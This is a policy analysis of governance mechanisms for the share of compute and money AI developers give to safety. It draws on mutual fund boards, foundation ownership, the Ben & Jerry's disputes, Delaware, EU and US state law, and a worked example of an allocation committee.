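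Investors can also sue the manager over the fee, but the legal test is hard to meet. In *Gartenberg v. Merrill Lynch Asset Management* (1982), a federal appeals court held that a fee is unlawful only if it bears no reasonable relationship to the services and could not have come from bargaining between independent parties. The Supreme Court adopted this test in *Jones v. Harris Associates* (2010). Courts consider the quality of the service, the manager's profit and savings from the fund's size, and they give considerable weight to the directors' decision if the directors were careful and well informed. Some managers have settled such cases, but investors have hardly ever won one at trial.

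Research on whether the boards lower fees is mixed. Peter Tufano and Matthew Sevick's *Board Structure and Fee-Setting in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry* (1997) found lower fees at funds whose boards were smaller and had a larger proportion of independent directors. Fees were also lower where directors sat on many of the same manager's other boards, perhaps because they knew more or had more bargaining power. The study compared funds with different boards, so it cannot rule out that managers who charge less also choose more independent directors.

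In *Mutual Fund Advisory Fees* (2001), John Freeman and Stewart Brown found that mutual funds paid about twice as much as public pension funds for managing shares, and they blamed the mutual funds' boards for not bargaining. Mutual funds require more service than a pension fund with a single client, which may explain part of the gap. In *Competition in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2007), John Coates and Glenn Hubbard argued that investors restrain fees by moving money away from expensive funds, which would make boards less important than critics think.

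Romer and Rosenthal's work on budgets suggests why an annual veto might achieve so little. If the directors refuse to renew the manager's contract, the fund may be left without a manager, and many investors chose the fund because of the current one. Directors can extend the old contract for a few months while they negotiate, but they rarely want to end it. An AI developer's committee would have a similar problem if its only power were to reject the whole compute budget.

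The manager's duty to supply information would be more useful at an AI developer than the veto. A board that had to receive and question a yearly breakdown of compute before voting would know more than most outsiders assume AI boards know now. Mutual funds also publish their fees, which allowed economists to compare their boards. Nobody could repeat Tufano and Sevick's study on AI developers, because the companies do not publish how much of their revenue and compute goes to safety.

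### Danish companies with foundation owners

In Denmark, foundations control several large companies, including Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. A founder typically gives a controlling block of shares to a foundation, which has no owners and cannot easily be dissolved. Its charter usually requires it to look after the company and often to support charitable causes. A public authority supervises these foundations. Outside investors may own most of the company by value while the foundation holds most of the votes.

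*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners did at least as well as others. Many economists would expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, because nobody at the top profits personally from good management. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that these companies had more stable ownership, changed managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer.

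These findings suggest that a company need not fall behind when its controlling owner isn't seeking profit, but they do not show that foundation ownership caused the good results. A founder is more likely to create a foundation around a company that already does well, and a company in trouble may have to sell control to raise money. Researchers can adjust for size and industry, but they can't as easily adjust for a founder's judgement about which companies will last. Denmark's supervision of foundations may also explain some of the success.

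A company can survive even if its mission doesn't. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that Novo Nordisk and the American chocolate maker Hershey avoid severe conflict because the missions of the foundation and trust that control them are closely aligned with investors' interests. When Novo Nordisk sells more medicine, its foundation has more to give away. The OpenAI Foundation's grantmaking is aligned with investors' interests in the same way, because the foundation owns about a quarter of the company. Its safety mission is much less aligned with them, because delaying a release can cost the foundation money.

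Foundation ownership could therefore help an AI developer keep the same controller for the long term, which matters for research that takes ten years. The Danish evidence is little help in judging whether that controller would give up revenue for outsiders' safety. It also comes from companies that borrowed cautiously, whereas AI developers depend on huge amounts of new capital and cannot easily risk displeasing those who provide it.

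### Ben & Jerry's independent board

Ben & Jerry's is a better test of what happens when the mission and the owner's profits conflict. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to an independent board that would protect its social mission and brand. Unilever could not remove nine of the eleven directors, who chose their own successors. It appointed the other two, including the chief executive, and kept responsibility for finance and operations. So the independent directors had authority over the mission but did not control the staff or most of the money.

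For about twenty years the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private, and the board had some influence. The directors said in a later lawsuit that they objected in 2008 to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept it open. Closing a factory is a decision about resources, so this is the closest the case comes to a board persuading an owner to accept a cost for other people's benefit.

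Open conflict between Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever began in 2021, when the directors refused to renew the Israeli licence. Unilever later made the licence permanent. The two sides also fought repeatedly about money. Fried and Reiter describe the disputes up to early 2026.

| When | Dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Directors allege that Unilever withheld charitable funds and their own pay | Unilever agrees in a settlement to pay $5 million over two years to humanitarian groups |
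| 2023–24 | Unilever rejects the chair's choice of recipients | An arbitrator finds the first refusal reasonable; the directors sue after a second |
| 2025 | Unilever says the Ben & Jerry's Foundation is resisting an audit | Unilever cuts off about $5 million a year |

The settlement gave the chair of the directors a say over where the $5 million went, but each donation needed Unilever's consent, which Unilever could not unreasonably withhold. The two sides could therefore end up in court over any donation. Unilever also promised Palestinian almond farmers $2 million a year for at least ten years, though the directors later claimed that it had not paid.

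In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into a separate business, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years, counting years already served, which removed the chair and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned instead. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that the charitable foundation joined the directors' lawsuit after Magnum stopped funding it. Magnum replied that it was committed to continuing the funding and that its changes complied with the merger agreement.

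In August 2026 a judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Days later the company named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). Ben Cohen, a co-founder, told Wells-Spackman that the new directors were improperly appointed and that the changes undermined the mission. A spokesperson said they gave the company the governance that the merger agreement called for.

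### What Fried and Reiter take from the comparison with OpenAI

Fried and Reiter compare Ben & Jerry's with OpenAI as it was from 2019. At both companies, self-appointed directors could put a mission ahead of investors' profit. OpenAI's directors controlled the whole business and had no duty to its investors, while the Ben & Jerry's directors had a limited remit. But each board made one dramatic decision that harmed or endangered investors and had the opposite of its intended effect, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They conclude that guardians of a mission may do too much as well as too little.

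Two cases are weak support for a general rule, and the damage at Ben & Jerry's is hard to measure. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a short period around the announcement about Israel, but Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it published disappointing financial results at about the same time. Gioino gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when even more of the decline could have had other causes. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The twenty years without open conflict are some evidence in the arrangement's favor, though the paper gives more attention to the five that followed.

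The paper also argues that guardians at one or two AI developers would do society little good, because rivals would take the profitable opportunities those companies gave up. This objection is serious for a committee that delays a product, but weaker for one that funds safety research, since other developers can use published results for free. But a company that spends heavily on such research still has fewer chips for its next model, which helps its competitors.

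The disputes over money are more relevant to an allocation body than the licence is. Unilever could outlast its critics because it controlled the cash, and the independent directors had to go to court over amounts that were trivial for a company of its size. Anthropic's trustees are in a comparable position when they rely on the company for information and resources, although their power to elect directors gives them more leverage than Ben & Jerry's directors ever had. Magnum's changes to the terms of office also raise the question of whether an owner can remove independent directors from any such body by rewriting the eligibility rules. The former directors have asked the court in New York to let them challenge those changes, and a ruling on the surviving claims about control of the company may answer that question.

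## What laws and government agreements require

Ben & Jerry's directors relied on a contract with the company's owner and had to go to court to enforce it. Public law can bind an AI developer more firmly than a contract, because the developer cannot rewrite it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both subject to Delaware's law on public benefit corporations (PBCs). The largest developers must also follow EU and state rules on severe risks, and six companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. The relevance of each to a dispute over compute depends on whether it requires an oversight body, whether it covers money or chips, and who can enforce it.

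### Delaware's law on public benefit corporations

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance shareholders' interests against other people's and a public purpose. It does not require a committee or set a budget. Directors owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they must weigh. A decision about the balance satisfies their duties to the company and its shareholders if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

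A director's shareholding does not count as a conflict of interest unless it would count as one at an ordinary company. Dario Amodei could therefore probably vote as a disinterested director on how much of Anthropic's revenue and compute goes to safety, despite his large shareholding.

A Delaware court applied this protection on 29 July 2026. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the case, which concerned MPower Financing, a PBC running short of cash. A committee of independent directors approved a rescue that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that directors who hand over control must get the best price available. The court held that this rule does not bind directors of a PBC, because they must also consider other interests. It dismissed the claim because the shareholders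 accepted that the committee was independent and challenged only its search for a better offer, not how it balanced the interests.

The ruling helps directors who want to spend heavily on safety, but it would equally protect directors who chose to spend little. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. A board could follow this advice in one paragraph and still approve whatever compute budget management proposed.

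Few people can sue. At an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they must together own 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's share offering therefore lowered its threshold from $30 billion, which is 2% of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, to $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price. Reed Hastings, one of its directors, still holds too few shares to sue alone. OpenAI is still unlisted, and 2% of it is worth roughly $15 billion, judging by the value of the foundation's stake.

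Users and people whom an accident might harm cannot sue under this law unless they buy shares. A campaign group could raise $2 million to buy Anthropic shares, but to sue on the company's behalf it would normally need to have owned shares when the board made the decision. It would then have to overcome the directors' legal protection. The lower threshold makes it easier to file a lawsuit over how much revenue and compute goes to safety, but it hardly improves the chance of winning.

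The statute's reporting duty may be more useful. At least every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement of its public benefit objectives, the standards its board chose for measuring progress, and facts about how it performed against them. If Anthropic's board chose the share of compute that goes to safety as a standard, the company would have to report that share to thousands of shareholders, and it would soon become public. But the board could equally choose the number of safety papers, and then the statement would not have to disclose how compute is divided.

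### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's rules cover more of how a company is organised. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which its drafters expected to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

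The chapter requires each company to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level. A company can comply by giving oversight to a committee of its supervisory board or to another suitable independent body, such as a council, but it may propose a different arrangement. It must also make executives who run research or products responsible for managing the risks, and an executive who does not run either responsible for monitoring them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports separating these two jobs, since doing so keeps the hard-to-measure work away from someone with sales targets.

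The next measure requires a company's management bodies to "oversee the allocation of resources" to the people responsible for managing severe risks, and the resources must be appropriate to those risks. They include staff, money, access to information and compute. This measure comes closer than anything else in these laws and agreements to requiring oversight of how a developer divides its compute.

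Its reach is still limited, because it sets no minimum and covers only people with an assigned responsibility for severe risks. The measure would clearly apply if executives took chips from the team that tests whether models can help with biological weapons. It would be harder to apply to researchers whose work might help control models in five years, and it does nothing for subscribers who have reached their usage limits. The phrase "management bodies" could also include the executives. The chapter distinguishes supervisory from executive management elsewhere, but not in the measure on resources, so a company could argue that its executives' own quarterly review is enough. That reading would defeat much of the measure's purpose, and the chapter asks signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose.

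The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, also receives information that no outsider in America is known to get. Before or soon after releasing a model, a company must give the office a report describing the access and other resources it gave its own testing teams and outside evaluators. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report every six months. The public sees at most a summary, but the office could use the full reports to see whether testers were getting fewer chips as models grew, even though the reports don't have to give the safety share.

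OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but it can choose how to show that it complies.

The Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion, enough to affect its budget. But the Commission can only enforce the Act, and the four duties do not mention committees or compute. To punish a company for underfunding its testers, the Commission would probably have to show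 that the tests or safeguards were inadequate as a result.

It would also need people who could judge that. When the Code appeared in July 2025, the chairs who drafted the chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and warned that existing staff were always working to urgent deadlines.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

American states have relied mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe in it the internal governance that will put it into practice. The law doesn't require a committee or a particular level of spending.

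A developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially misleading statements about doing so. This could make a promise about compute enforceable. If OpenAI had written its 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute into such a framework, with a stated total and timetable, California's attorney general could have sued when the company did not provide it. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than a fifth of OpenAI's compute was worth. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague and little reason to include a percentage.

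SB 53 also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers, and to pass the reports to directors at least every quarter. A safety researcher who was refused chips for an important test could use the channel to tell the board, which might otherwise see only an annual total. However, the refusal would have to create a serious danger, which most disputes over compute do not.

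New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 and carries penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also sets up an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises insurers. This is a little closer to the arrangement that supports Britain's with-profits committees, whose disputes can reach a regulator, but the act does not instruct the office to decide how developers should divide their resources.

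Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor who tests whether a company has followed its own framework can examine resources only as far as the framework mentions them. If the framework promises "adequate capacity" for safety tests, the auditor can ask for budgets but has no figure to compare them with, whereas the auditor could check a promise of 5% of research compute against the chip logs. An auditor might also discover a shortage indirectly, for example by finding that a required test never ran because nobody could get the chips.

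Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) mentions new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. The state's two main proposals were SB 813, which in an early form would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405, which would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Better auditors would make the Illinois audits more credible but would not expand their scope.

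### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which has four parts:

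1. Internal controls must monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and must stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team must check that the controls work and see that problems are fixed.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator must assess the same controls from outside.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" must receive reports from these teams and auditors and make sure that any problems are fixed.

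The accord goes further than the state laws because it explicitly calls for a board committee. At Google and Meta, this presumably means the parent company's board, where the AI laboratory's share of revenue and chips is also settled. But the accord's four parts do not mention budgets or compute. The committee's best argument for resources would be its duty to see that problems are fixed. If an auditor found that monitoring had been switched off because it used too many chips, the committee could tell management to provide the resources to restore it. It would have no comparable argument for research that no auditor had found missing.

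Each company may choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides no common or government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company could therefore choose an auditor who asks few questions about staffing.

The White House met the companies on 3 December and announced some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic might use their existing safety committees, although OpenAI's belongs to the foundation's board rather than the company's. In early December it was too soon to know whether any signatory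 would meet the deadlines.

No regulator can penalise a company just for ignoring the accord. A company that falsely said in public that it had an independent committee could face a claim for misleading customers or investors, but a company with an independent but weak committee would not.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise competition concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. An agreement among companies on a minimum share of compute for safety would carry a similar risk, because rivals would be agreeing to hold chips back from products. A legislature could impose the same minimum without that risk.

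### Whether the law should require internal bodies

| Law or agreement | Oversight body | Money or compute | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's PBC law | Not required | Only through the general duty to balance interests | Shareholders above the threshold |
| EU Code of Practice | A committee is one accepted way to comply | Yes, for people responsible for severe risks | The Commission, through the AI Act |
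| State laws on advanced AI | Not required; Illinois requires an outside audit | Mainly where a developer's own framework mentions them | State authorities |
| White House accord | A board committee | Not mentioned | Nobody |

OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware are stronger than most of these requirements, but they bind only OpenAI. Legislators would need to write a new requirement if they wanted every large developer to have a body that oversees how it divides its resources.

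Competition is a good reason to require such a committee by law. Anthropic cited its rivals when it dropped its promise to pause, and a rule for all large developers would answer that concern, at least within one jurisdiction. The rule would also last longer than a company policy, which executives can change quickly. Finally, a regulator can check whether a committee exists, meets and receives figures long before anyone knows whether the company's safety work has succeeded.

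Opponents would rather have the law specify the required result. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July 2026, largely takes this approach. Under its standard, developers must adequately reduce catastrophic risk, and competing private verifiers would judge whether they had. The government would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that AI moves faster than any law. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work".

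Britain's with-profits rules lend some support to the case against requiring these committees by law, because insurers sometimes formally complied with little evidence that anyone had challenged management. AI developers could easily respond to a similar law in the same way, by appointing committees that are unlikely to object and that hold four short meetings a year. Companies also differ in structure, so a committee that suits Anthropic might have nothing to decide at a laboratory whose parent company sets its budget.

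But it is hard to judge a developer by results when the harm is rare and severe. A developer that neglects safety may go years without a catastrophe, so a verifier must judge its precautions, which eventually requires asking how many people and chips it devotes to them. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". An outcome standard for catastrophic risk also leaves out ordinary users, and it gives a company no reason to pay for research that won't produce benefits until after the next review.

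The case for requiring disclosure of resources is therefore stronger than the case for requiring a particular committee. Regulators and verifiers could use the figures under either approach, and companies could keep their own structures. Disclosure also has better political prospects. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports Representative Sam Liccardo's view that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. Trahan's office said the bill would make the subject of California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on advanced AI a federal matter, so it could replace the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

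## What experts propose, and how an allocation committee could work

No law sets the share of compute that an AI developer must give to safety work, so each company can design a body to oversee that division however it likes. Outside experts have graded the existing arrangements and proposed several others. Most of their proposals concern the risks of particular models and would need some adapting to handle disputes over compute.

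### How reviewers grade the current arrangements

The most detailed recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Five of the companies also answered its questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

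| Company | Governance grade | Structure | Reviewers' comments on who has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | Public benefit corporation with a trust | Has an officer responsible for its scaling policy |
| OpenAI | C | Public benefit corporation under a foundation | Leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C- | Part of Google | Unclear who, apart from executives, can halt a deployment |
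| Meta | D+ | Ordinary company | Framework gives the board no power over deployment |
| xAI | F | Part of SpaceX | No advisory, audit or oversight body |

The comments in the last column come from the reviewers' assessment of the companies' safety frameworks, which they graded separately. The other four companies, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, received a D- or an F for governance.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no counterpart to Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, with a public purpose in its charter, but it dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing it and was still claiming it in court a year later. Benefit corporation status would not protect a safety budget for long if a company can drop it so quietly. Google, Meta and xAI have since signed the White House accord, so each may soon have a board committee on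 AI controls.

The governance grades are of little use for judging how companies allocate compute. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and only one concerns the company's structure. None of the 37 indicators covers the share of money or chips that goes to safety, so a company could halve that share and keep its B. The Future of Life Institute says it chose indicators on which public evidence could distinguish the companies, and it gives security spending as an example of something it cannot assess. Outside grades will leave out the share that goes to safety until companies publish their figures. The evidence behind the grades also predates the attack on Hugging Face and the special share that gave Anthropic's founders control.

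In its whistleblowing scores, the institute gave OpenAI and Google full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, and gave Anthropic, Meta and xAI zero. A zero may simply mean that the institute found no information. A separate channel matters in a dispute over chips because the person who refuses a safety team's request is usually a senior executive, and a researcher can hardly complain through a channel that the same executive controls.

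### What experts supported in 2023

An older survey dealt more directly with resources. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. Fifty-one experts, about half of whom worked at AI developers, replied and rated 50 practices on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

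Setting up a board risk committee scored 1.4 on average, almost exactly the mean for the whole list. Having a significant fraction of employees work on safety rather than capabilities scored 1.7, and nobody who rated it disagreed. This is weaker evidence of support for protecting safety's resources than it looks, because "significant" could mean 5% to one expert and 40% to another, and both could strongly agree. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. They also chose the experts, probably favouring people they knew. The statement covered staff but not chips.

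When asked what the list lacked, several experts mentioned the need to balance profits against benefits to society. No later survey is known to have repeated the questions. In 2023 the researchers found no public sign that any leading developer had a board risk committee, a practice that scored 1.4. OpenAI and Anthropic have since partly adopted it by creating safety committees, but outsiders can't tell whether companies have adopted the practice that scored 1.7.

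### A third of the research budget

The best-known numerical proposal is that large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made it in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*.

A third of the estimated $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025 would have been about $1.4 billion. In the first half of 2026, the company used at least $5.93 billion of compute for research and internal purposes, a third of which is nearly $2 billion. A safety team could not spend such sums well at short notice, because it would first have to find people and design experiments. A developer in a hurry to comply would be more likely to relabel existing work as safety work.

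The fraction reflects a judgement about priorities rather than an estimate of what the necessary research would cost, so a committee that adopted it would have trouble explaining why a quarter was too little. It still has some use as a reference point. If management proposes 3%, a committee can ask why that is so far below what some of the field's most senior researchers recommend.

Public money could also pay for chips outside the companies, so safety research would not have to compete for the companies' own compute. Outside researchers would still need access to the models. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral let anyone download many of their models, while Google DeepMind says researchers it funds "may receive access", according to the Future of Life Institute. A public fund would work best for research on openly available models, and research on other models would depend on the companies'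 consent.

### Ethics boards and a compulsory safety committee

Other proposals describe a body without specifying the amount. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, list five choices a company must make: what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it gets. Of the six possible responsibilities they suggest, advising the directors on strategy is the closest to allocation, because the board could argue for more safety research or warn against a commercial plan that would tempt the company to cut corners.

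They expect such advice to work better if the ethics board can speak directly to the directors, ideally to a risk committee, and if the directors care about risk. They also point out that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they rely on the ethics board to do it. Similarly, executives might stop asking whether safety staff have enough chips once a committee exists to do that.

Two failures show how fragile an advisory body can be. Google closed its external AI council a week after announcing it, because of protests over some of the members. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned. Axon put the plan on hold at about the same time, so the resignations may have had some effect, but members can resign only once.

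Fan and Nguyen propose amending state corporate law to make a safety committee compulsory, modelled on the audit committee that listed American companies must have. It would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. It would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and draw on experts inside and outside the company. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but consider the expense justified.

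The comparison with audit committees is weak because auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed standards, while there is no agreed standard for how much safety research is enough. Fan and Nguyen also suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association could publish a list of candidates. That would make recruitment easier, but it would let an investors' organisation influence who checks the companies its members own. The proposed committee would have no stated power over budgets, so a company could comply fully while its safety staff ran short of chips.

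### How the designs compare

Insurance offers a more practical template. Shepherds Friendly, a British mutual insurer, has a committee that considers surplus, costs and strategic investments on behalf of the insurer's members. Shepherds Friendly's *Terms of Reference Fair Members Benefit Committee (incorporating the With-Profits Committee)* (2022) sets out the committee's rules in a few pages. The table compares this committee with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and the two proposals.

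| | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's LTBT | Ethics board | Compulsory safety committee | Insurer's committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Safety and security | The company's public benefit purpose | Can include research priorities and commercial strategy | AI safety and compliance | Fairness to members, including surplus and costs |
| Members | Part-time directors of the foundation | Five trustees by design, with no financial stake | Company's choice | Three independent safety experts | At least three, including two non-executive directors |
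| Appointed by | Presumably the foundation's board | Existing trustees | Company's choice | Presumably the company's board | Insurer's board |
| Reports to | Foundation's board | No higher body | Directors, ideally a risk committee | Company's board | Insurer's board |
| Access to data | Chair gets the company board's papers | On reasonable request | Company's choice | Periodic audits | Papers five days before each meeting |
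| Staff | None known | Can request resources | Company's choice | In-house and outside experts | Company secretary and outside advisers |
| Power | Approval right on safety and security | Elects most directors, otherwise advises | Usually advice | Recommends rules to the board | Advice, plus its own statement to policyholders |
| Protection from removal | None known | Trustees choose one another each year | Depends on its charter or contract | Same as other directors | None stated |

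OpenAI's committee has no known staff, and Not For Private Gain calls for the company to publish specific figures for the committee's resources so that outsiders can track them from year to year. The insurer's committee has modest powers, but it is the only one of the five whose written remit clearly includes surplus. The actuary who knows the fund attends every meeting, so members can question a specialist instead of relying on a summary from the chief executive. This arrangement would be easy to copy.

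### An invented committee

A developer that wanted to combine the useful parts of these designs could set up an allocation committee of three independent directors, one of whom has run a large computing system. The chief compute officer and the head of safety would attend but not vote. Two analysts would work for the committee full time and could read logs of which teams use which chips. The committee would receive papers five days before each quarterly meeting and could hire outside advisers at the company's expense.

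Users get no seat on the committee, because an AI company's customers want different things and nobody could fairly represent them all. Shepherds Friendly handles a similar problem by giving its committee complaint summaries, as well as reports from a separate group that collects members' views. An AI developer could give its committee records of outages, usage limits and cancellations.

Management might still capture such a committee by winning its members over until they stop objecting. It could propose friendly candidates, pay them in shares or hint at a later consulting contract. The developer in this example appoints members for three years, pays them a fixed fee and bars them from working for it for two years after they leave. The board can end a term early only if it publishes its reasons. These rules would stop crude forms of capture. They would do less about familiarity, since people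 who meet the same executives every quarter tend to adopt their view of what is reasonable. Fixed terms help a little, but they also mean that members leave just as they have learned how the company works.

### A request for six units of compute

A hypothetical developer has 100 units of compute. It uses 50 to serve users, 45 to make its models more capable and 5 for safety work, so safety has 10% of the 50 units used for research. When demand jumps, the company has to move 6 units from research to serving users. Management wants to take 4 from capability research and 2 from safety. That would leave 41 units for capability and 3 for safety, which is 6.8% of the remaining 44 research units. If all 6 came from capability research, safety would keep its 5 units, and its share would rise to 11.4%.

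If the committee has only **advisory power**, it tells management that it opposes the cut, and management makes the cut anyway, leaving safety with 3 units. The meeting may still be useful, because an executive who has to explain the request to well-informed people might discover that one of the 2 units was running tests for a model due out next month. But the discovery helps only if the executive is willing to reconsider.

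**Comply or explain.** Management must now give its reasons in writing. Unlike an insurer's committee, this one has no regulator to notify. If the explanation goes to shareholders, they may well approve of taking compute from safety to serve more customers. It would put more pressure on management if it went to the trustees at Anthropic, who can replace directors, or to the SSC at OpenAI. Publishing it would also help, because a company that advertises its concern for safety would be reluctant to announce that safety had fallen from 10% to 6.8% of research compute. It might take 1 unit instead of 2, which would leave safety with 4 units, or 9.1%.

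**An approval right** protects safety staff much better if it covers only decisions to take chips away from safety, rather than the whole plan, because its scope determines which budget applies after a refusal. If the committee must approve the whole plan and refuses, none of the 6 units move, safety keeps 5, and customers face outages. Management knows the committee would be blamed for those outages, so the committee would probably give in. If the committee's approval is needed only for taking chips away from safety, it can refuse the 2 units without stopping the other 4, and management can find the missing 2 in capability research.

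Critics could fairly object that either version is too slow, because demand can jump over a weekend and the committee meets four times a year. The company could let management move chips immediately but require it to return them within 30 days unless the committee agrees to a longer loan. Lending 2 units for a month would take away 2 of the 60 unit-months that safety would have had that year, or about 3%. Executives could abuse the exception by declaring one emergency after another, so the company would need to limit how often they use it.

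**A fixed minimum.** If safety must always get at least 10% of research compute, the minimum falls to 4.4 units when research shrinks to 44. Management can take 0.6 units from safety without asking anyone and must take the other 5.4 from capability research. The rule is quick to apply and requires no argument about the merits of a particular test. A minimum of 5% of all compute would have protected all 5 units. If serving users grew to 80 units and left 20 for research, the first rule would guarantee safety only 2 units, while the second would still guarantee 5.

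A minimum also gives management the strongest reason to relabel work. Suppose management cuts the safety teams to 3 units, as it originally wanted, and then reclassifies 1.4 units of capability research as safety work. The report to the committee shows 4.4 units and full compliance, though the safety teams have lost 2. The two analysts are the best defence against this, since they could set the definitions at the start of the year and ask about any project whose label changes.

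**Its own compute budget.** Finally, the committee could hold the 5 units itself and have the head of safety run them from day to day. Management would have to bargain to use them. For example, management might borrow 2 units for two months and repay 3 units for two months once new chips arrive, so safety work would lose 4 unit-months and later get 6 back. Both sides gain if the surge in demand is temporary and the experiments can wait. This kind of trade is more natural here than under any of the other powers. But the committee would be running chips as well as overseeing management, so somebody else would have to check whether it used them well.

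| Power | Units for safety | Share of research compute | Units taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, which management rejects | 3 | 6.8% | 4 |
| Comply or explain, with a compromise | 4 | 9.1% | 5 |
| Approval right over safety's chips, if the committee refuses | 5 | 11.4% | 6 |
| Minimum of 10% of research compute | 4.4 | 10% | 5.4 |
| Own compute budget, if it lends nothing | 5 | 11.4% | 6 |

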